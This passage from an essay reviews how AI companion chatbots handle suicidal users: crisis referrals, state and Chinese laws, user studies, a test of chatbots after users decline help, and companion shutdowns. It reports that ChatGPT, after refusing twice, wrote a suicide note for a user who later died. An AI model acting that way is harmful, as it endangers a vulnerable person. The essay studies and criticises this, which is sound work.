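Therabot kept talking even to people who refused further care and wouldn't answer the team's calls. Jacobson argued that it was better for them to have something they were willing to use. *AI and Suicide Prevention* also says that cutting off a conversation during a crisis may itself do harm. The argument for stopping is that each reply from a model can make things worse, as some simulations have shown. Therabot's staff could step in if that happened. A companion without staff takes a greater risk by continuing, though silence could also be dangerous.

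After four weeks, participants' symptoms had fallen from baseline by about 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating disorders, though some participants would have improved anyway. The chatbot was also purpose-built, with clinicians reading its replies and a team ready to phone. The results therefore don't show what a similar chatbot would achieve alone, and are weak support for an unsupervised companion.

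The services differ most in what happens after the software raises a flag.

| Service | Who reviews the flag | What they can do | Check that help arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's crisis banner | Nobody, as a rule | The user decides whether to call | None described |
| CHAI's filter | Software | Block or replace the reply, and show a crisis notice | None described |
| ChatGPT's Trusted Contact | Trained reviewers | Send or withhold an alert | Left to the contact |
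| Therabot | Care team | Call or text the user, assess them, connect them to care | Staff could ask the user directly |

Anthropic has a separate procedure for concerns that reach it in other ways, such as a report from a user or a third party. It says it then assesses how specific and imminent the risk is, but its protocol does not list what staff can do next.

### What state laws require

These companies have no common standard for when a person should step in. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Guidance for Individuals Receiving Assistance and Services* states that there is "no current threshold" for what counts as a behavioural health crisis or when human intervention is needed. In its example, a chatbot may take "I want to go to sleep and not wake up" for a figure of speech, although the statement should lead to an assessment by a clinician or crisis worker.

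Clinicians have thresholds for escalation, though imperfect ones. *AI and Suicide Prevention* points to their duty of care, the legal limits on when and how they may act, and tools such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which gives them common terms for describing severity. The paper lists when and how to escalate among the questions the AI industry has not agreed on.

State laws have settled the much smaller question of when a companion must mention a crisis line. *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts eleven states that had passed chatbot laws by June 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) finds that all the enacted companion laws require operators to make reasonable efforts to refer suicidal users to crisis resources. The laws in Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover threats to other people, and those in Georgia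 and Washington include self-harm related to eating disorders.

The table compares four of the laws. The entries for California, New York and Oregon come from the statutes, and those for Washington come from *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026).

| State | In force | What triggers the duty | Required response | If the user stays at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | Suicidal ideation or self-harm that the user expresses | Refer to crisis services | No specific duty |
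| California | January 2026 | Suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm that the user expresses | Refer to crisis services | No specific duty |
| Oregon | January 2027 | Suicidal or self-harm ideation or intent | Refer to the 988 line, or optionally a youth line for users under 25 | "Additional intervention" |
| Washington | January 2027 | Suicidal ideation or self-harm, including eating disorders | Refer to crisis services, by an automated or a human response | No specific duty |

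None of the four requires a clinician to review a flagged conversation or anyone to find out whether the user got help. Washington mentions human responses, but an automated one is enough.

Operators have a lot of discretion over what triggers a response. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation or self-harm. Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* notes that the law doesn't define an expression of self-harm, or say which efforts are reasonable beyond the referral. An operator could therefore treat Pennsylvania's example as a trigger or as a remark about being tired. The penalties, which Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* puts at up to $15,000 a day, give operators a reason to be careful.

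The laws also encourage operators to lower their thresholds. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) lets a person injured by a violation sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Failing to refer a suicidal user could be a violation, but showing a crisis line to someone who is merely fed up is not, so a cautious operator will show it often.

These duties do not help people who never mention self-harm, such as someone who stops taking medication or stops improving, as Ruth did at her sixth session.

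### Oregon's second step

Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) contains something close to a step-up rule. It requires operators to use clinical best practices and expertise to decide how the companion will respond to a user who continues to express suicidal or self-harm ideation after a referral. This matches the principle of self-correction in stepped care, because the requirement applies when the first response has failed.

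Gluck notes that the law doesn't define "additional intervention", so it is unclear whether operators must do more than provide resources. An operator might comply with a longer message, a set of questions about safety or a call from a counsellor. The law also doesn't specify how long the companion has to keep track, and a user might "continue" in the next message or three weeks later.

The longer reading would be feasible because Oregon's definition of an AI companion covers only systems that retain information from earlier interactions. An app that stores the name of Ruth's dog could also store the fact that it gave her a crisis number on Monday. Oregon could make the rule much stronger by setting a review date and requiring the operator to ask whether the referral helped.

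### Counting referrals

From July 2027, operators in California must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will post the data. Oregon and Washington require operators to publish a similar count themselves.

Referral counts will be hard to compare between operators. If someone is in distress from six in the evening until midnight, an operator with a two-hour limit like Claude's might count three or four referrals, while one that shows a notice after every worrying message might count 40. A rising total could mean more distressed users, more users overall or a lower threshold. It won't show how many people needed a referral and didn't get one, or how many made the call.

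According to the California Legislature's analysis, an earlier version of the state's bill would have required annual counts of how often the operator detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot itself brought up the subject, along with regular audits by an independent third party. The final law has none of these requirements. Counting how often the chatbot raised the subject would have been especially useful because it measures the companion's behaviour as well as the user's.

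### China's duty to contact someone

China requires more than any of these four states. Its rules for AI services that offer continuing emotional interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes two levels of response. If a user shows extreme emotions, the provider must generate calming content and encourage them to seek help. If the user's life is in danger, the provider must intervene and promptly contact their guardian or emergency contact.

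A draft of the rules went further, requiring a human to take over the conversation when a user clearly brought up self-harm. Carnegie Endowment (2026) called this logistically complicated and cited the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that users who thought the conversation was private could be distressed if another person suddenly joined, which might make the crisis worse. OpenAI notifies the user before a review, which reduces that shock but doesn't remove it.

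The duty to contact someone resembles a compulsory version of Trusted Contact, since users must provide a guardian or emergency contact when they register. How well it works depends heavily on how accurately the provider detects danger, because false alarms could easily outnumber true ones, and some would go to people the user would never have chosen. Latham & Watkins' summary mentions no requirement for a trained person to check the conversation first.

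Providers must assess the safety of their service before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers how they identify users in extreme situations and how they respond. Provincial regulators review the assessment reports every year.

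## Stepping down, and how users experience being stepped up

Companies can count the crisis messages they show, but those counts don't measure what users do next. Interviews and surveys give a partial answer. Many users like the idea of a route to human help, but few seem to ring a crisis line because a chatbot suggested it, and the people at greatest risk may want escalation least. Users' reactions also make it harder to know when to step down, since someone who stops mentioning distress because of a crisis message may be wrongly classed as recovered.

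### Limits that users set for themselves

For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK who had conditions such as depression, anxiety or PTSD and used language models, mostly ChatGPT, for support. Sixteen used one at least daily, and all 20 had previous experience of therapy.

The participants had worked out rough steps of their own. They found a language model useful for everyday worries, intrusive thoughts and loneliness, especially late at night or during a long wait for therapy. They wanted a human for a crisis, trauma or a complicated problem with other people. One woman said she would phone her GP if she were actively suicidal.

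Participants were asking for parts of stepped care, though they didn't use the term. They wanted stronger safeguards and a clear route to professional help, but not a ban, which would have taken away support they relied on. When one participant told ChatGPT she was really low, it told her to call her GP, which she found "actually very helpful". Another complained that a doctor starts with a questionnaire to see where you fall on a scale, whereas ChatGPT "just goes in kind of blind". A third wanted a daily check-in with a fixed set of questions.

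However, many of them were predicting what they would do in a crisis, and they may act differently during one. One participant pointed out that a suicidal person may lack the insight to accept help. Purohit and Heuer conclude that clinicians should judge whether a problem is too serious for a chatbot, and that nobody should expect a person in distress to judge this reliably.

A larger survey, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), supports that worry. It covered 202 adults who had sought emotional support from AI and had recent mental health problems. The more severe the participants' problems, the less they wanted the AI to escalate in a crisis. Most were already in clinical care, and their most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden other people.

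Alerting a friend or relative creates the burden these users were trying to avoid, so they may not turn on an opt-in feature such as Trusted Contact. But alerting someone against their wishes could lead them to switch products or say less.

### After the crisis message

In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had kept recommending one. One respondent got frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling.

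Zero out of 53 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Only four respondents described active suicidal thoughts, so a helpline may not have been the obvious choice for the rest. But low helpline use is common elsewhere too. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 3,800 people a month complete a self-test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch suicide prevention helpline's website. Seventy per cent score high, yet fewer than 10% of those who complete the test go on to the page about contacting the helpline. Even if all of them had scored high, they would make up fewer than one in seven of the high scorers.

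Some people seek other help after talking to a chatbot. In the study by Ajmani and colleagues, 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer, and 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested. One person called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge" that got them through the night until they could ring their therapist. The study had no comparison group, so some of these people might have sought help anyway, and people who found a chatbot useful may have been more willing to write about it. Still, the results don't support the idea that chatbots simply replace human help.

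Calling a helpline can also lead to further care. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review, describes a US study in which 44% of the suicidal or crisis callers whom a lifeline referred to mental health care went on to use it. Those callers had already spoken to a person. If only one in ten people who saw a helpline number on a screen called it, and 44% of those callers then reached care, the crisis message would have led roughly 4 in 100 people to treatment.

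The way a chatbot delivers the message probably matters too. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) uses the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the harm that can result when a scripted warning interrupts a supportive conversation and the user feels rejected. The idea is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The paper is conceptual, and its examples of users' reactions appear to come from one set of interviews, *It happened to be the perfect thing*, in which most participants found chatbots kind and patient. *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, a systematic review, also mentions users who felt abandoned when a chatbot ended a conversation about suicide without explanation, but cites only one source.

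*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a chatbot repeated the same refusal word for word, the user either escalated or stopped interacting. Other users rephrase their messages, which Character.AI's keyword filter forced people to do if they wanted to continue. All three reactions can make a user's later messages less informative.

It is harder to find out whether people disclose less after a crisis message, because accounts like these come from users willing to talk. A company could test this by randomly varying the wording of its message, then comparing how often users return and what they discuss over the next month. It would also need to ask users how they are, because a message that made them stop disclosing distress might otherwise look like the one that helped most.

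### When the user says no

Many chatbots step down after a user refuses help, even though a refusal does not show that the user is safer. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". Nothing in the script suggested that the user was recovering.

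The chatbots suggested outside help in their first reply in 99.7% of conversations, but they differed widely in how long they kept suggesting it. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten refusals. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one stopped sooner.

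A model can stop repeating a referral and still respond to the danger. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but rarely asked about safety once the subject had changed. A user who has just refused a phone number may well benefit more from a good question than from seeing the number nine more times.

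Of 8,818 replies that urged users to seek help after they had refused it, only 2% asked what was stopping them. The answer would often determine what to suggest next. Repeating the first suggestion helps neither someone who can't afford therapy nor someone who is afraid of being judged, and each needs a different one.

Nepal and colleagues also had the simulated user ask to change the subject and then send ten messages about medieval history. The chatbots made another referral during this phase in about half of the conversations. They were far more likely to do so if the user had originally expressed an intention to act, so the severity of the first disclosure did have some lasting effect.

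The simulated users all followed the same script, whereas real users would have explained themselves, softened or changed their minds. The researchers also tested the models without the extra instructions and safety layers of consumer apps. Even so, the test showed that a user can lower the level of response just by declining it, a rule few designers would choose deliberately.

### A therapist who didn't know

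NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a former public health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. She had become anxious and depressed the previous autumn and moved in with her parents. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression, helped her find a therapist. Neither her parents nor her therapist knew she was suicidal.

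Rottenberg disclosed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, which she had instructed to act as a therapist called Harry. The chatbot praised her courage and gave her a six-step list that included seeking professional support and contacting the 988 crisis line. It is unclear whether she ever contacted 988. The chatbot also refused twice to write a suicide note, then wrote one when she asked a third time. Her mother, Laura Reiley, later gave NPR the chat log of nearly 1,800 pages.

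Rottenberg already had a therapist, and the problem was that the therapist didn't know. The chatbot's advice to see one didn't address this, though it would count as a referral under most crisis rules. Ursula Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, thought the chatbot should have asked why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist and helped her find a way to do it. Nepal's results suggest that chatbots still rarely ask that kind of question.

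One case can show that a warning may go no further than the chat, even when the person has a caring family, a therapist and a chatbot that recommends professional help. It can't show how often this happens, or how often a chatbot persuades somebody to open up. A death is also much more likely to reach the news than a conversation that leads to a phone call the next morning.

The case also can't show what would have happened without ChatGPT. Reiley believes that her daughter would have confided more in real people, and might still be alive. That is possible, but people hide suicidal thoughts from therapists even when no chatbot is involved. The log is from an older model, so it is poor evidence of how a current version would reply.

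A participant in the interviews by Purohit and Heuer suggested that ChatGPT tell a user's therapist what the user was really thinking. In Rottenberg's case, this would have given the therapist the missing information. But another participant had told ChatGPT things he held back from his therapist because he knew it wouldn't judge him. If ChatGPT had reported to his therapist automatically, he might not have told ChatGPT either.

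It would be safer to start by helping the user share the information. The companion could offer to draft three sentences for the next appointment, let the user edit them, and later ask how the conversation went. In *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, Grohol (2026) notes that a chatbot can't verify whether someone has followed a safety plan. The companion can still ask, and if the user hasn't shared the information, that would be a good reason to try again.

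### What a companion could step down from

Clinicians review how a patient has responded to treatment before stepping them down or discharging them. They also plan for relapse with the patient, usually by agreeing on early warning signs and what to do if those signs return. Ruth, the invented patient, had both a review and a relapse plan before she left.

For an AI companion, stepping down could mean any of three changes, and each needs its own evidence.

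| Change | Example | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Return to ordinary talk | The user asks for a recipe and gets one | The user wants to, and the companion has dealt with any immediate danger |
| End heightened caution | The companion stops making extra safety checks | Repeated signs of improvement over several weeks |
| Reduce reliance on the companion | The user talks to it less and to other people more | The user can cope without it and has other support |

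A system that makes the first two changes together will often relax its precautions too soon. Rottenberg used ChatGPT mostly as a personal assistant, for recipes, cover letters and names for her new puppy. Those requests deserved ordinary answers, but they were no reason to disregard what else she had told it. A companion could help with the cover letter and still ask about the suicidal thoughts the next day.

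Staying stepped up indefinitely would also be a mistake. After the simulated user changed the subject, GPT-5.6 Luna asked about safety in 90.7% of its replies. Asking that often is defensible ten minutes after a user discloses suicidal thoughts, but it would be very frustrating six months later in a conversation about medieval history.

SLIP's release rule does not solve this problem, because it does not measure whether the person has improved.

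### Why a quiet week proves little

A user who stops sending worrying messages may have recovered, but they may also have moved to another app, learned which words bring up a warning, or become too ill to write. How strongly the change suggests recovery depends on how many users who are still at risk would also stop sending such messages.

Suppose, using invented figures, that half of the users who get a crisis message have recovered a month later, and that 80% of the recovered users send no worrying messages in the following week. This illustrates how quickly the absence of worrying messages loses its value as evidence of recovery.

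| Share of users still at risk who also send no worrying messages | Chance that a user with a quiet week has recovered |
|---|---|
| 20% | 80% |
| 60% | 57% |
| 80% | 50% |

In the last row, the chance of recovery is still 50% after a quiet week, the same as before it. A crisis message that makes people feel dismissed could move a service from the first row towards the last. The service would see fewer worrying messages and might conclude that its safety system was working.

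Cheerful messages are no better as evidence. They can come from mania, as with SLIP's fictional diarist, or from brief relief after reassurance. Some people also hide their distress, as they do with friends and doctors.

Asking the same questions at regular intervals, including about sleep, daily activities and contact with other people, would give better evidence. Users can still hide things in a questionnaire, but a low score at least means that they answered. If they don't answer, the system should treat the silence as a reason to check on them, as the English programme does with overdue patients.

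The step-down threshold should also differ from the step-up threshold. With a single PHQ-9 cut-off of 10, someone scoring 9, 11, 9 and 10 in successive weeks would cross it three times without any reliable change. A companion could instead step up at 10 and step down only after several lower scores, though the right numbers would have to come from testing.

### Losing the companion

Reducing reliance on a companion is the hardest of the three changes to study, because companies more often take companions away suddenly than help users leave gradually. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) identified 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company closed, restricted or substantially changed an AI companion. It compared posts in Reddit communities before and after each event and found immediate increases in expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal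 thoughts.

The size of these increases may not apply to companion changes in general. The researchers included events in which users lost access altogether, but included other changes only if there was a documented negative reaction, which excluded those that users accepted calmly. Reddit posts also can't show how a typical user felt, and an increase in suicidal expression doesn't measure suicide attempts. The differences between events are more informative. Reactions were worse when a change disrupted the relationship more and, on several measures, when the company gave users less help with the transition.

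In 2023, Replika removed its erotic role-play feature. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research comparing users' reaction with the reaction to OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4 with GPT-5. Both changes were unpopular, but Replika users expressed more sadness and more often wrote as if they had lost the companion completely. In a second study, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a beloved pet. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed, so their response seems closer to grief than to ordinary annoyance with a product.

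A change of tone can upset people even when the service remains available. Users called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "robotic", according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), and the backlash led OpenAI to temporarily restore GPT-4o for paying users. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that 22% of discussions about models involved personality drift without a change of version.

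If a companion steps up its response to distress by switching from its usual warmth to formal warnings, an attached user may feel that they have lost the companion just when they told it something serious. This is another reason for the companion to keep its usual voice and for a separate notice to give the crisis line.

### Planning an end, or keeping access

In *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, a viewpoint article in *JMIR AI*, Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should plan from the start for the end of AI mental health support. They are concerned about sudden shutdowns and "zombie AI", a system that remains available after an update has changed its personality or responsiveness.

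Their main proposal is to "scaffold then fade". The AI gives a lot of structured support at first, then gradually hands tasks over to the user. It might prompt someone to practise a coping skill every day, then twice a week, then leave them to do it alone. Users could control the pace, and they would get repeated reminders before any planned shutdown. They could also export a summary with the skills they had practised, a coping plan and a relapse plan.

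People at higher risk would get a longer wind-down, an earlier referral and, where possible, human oversight. If the service had to close suddenly, it would still explain why, acknowledge that the loss might hurt and point users to other support. There is some evidence for giving advance notice. In an experiment cited by Do and colleagues, warning people before ending an immersive AI interaction reduced their feelings of loss, especially among the most attached.

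Telling users at the start that the support will end could make them less willing to engage with it. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that fewer people drop out of time-limited psychotherapy than open-ended psychotherapy. It is unknown whether the same is true of AI support, and they present their whole framework as still needing validation.

They also argue that continued access may be better than even a well-planned ending. A person who has finished therapy could keep using the AI, which would notify the therapist if it detected signs of relapse. For someone with no other support nearby, withdrawing the AI could do more harm than keeping it.

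This argument is strong for the arrangement they describe, in which a therapist and client decide together to continue and the therapist can respond to a relapse. It is much weaker for a companion app with no clinician, where continued access may just mean that the subscription renews. The company also has a financial reason to call this support.

The worry about dependence is reasonable, but the evidence is mixed. Do and colleagues cite a longitudinal experiment in which heavier chatbot use was associated with more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with other people. Heavy use may have contributed to them, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. Kelly and colleagues distinguish dependence from grief, so a user's distress at losing a companion doesn't prove that the relationship was unhealthy.

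Grohol makes a more useful distinction between using a companion as a bridge to other people and using it as a retreat from them. A limit on hours would not distinguish between two people who each talk to a companion for an hour a night, even if one rehearses a difficult conversation and then has it, while the other cancels on friends to stay in and chat.

On balance, the evidence favours keeping access by default and reducing reliance gradually, with the user's agreement. Sudden withdrawal has upset many users, and nobody has shown that forcing stable users to leave makes them healthier. A companion could ask once a month who else the user has talked to about their problems. If the user repeatedly answers "nobody", the companion should help them find one person to tell before it starts cutting back its support.
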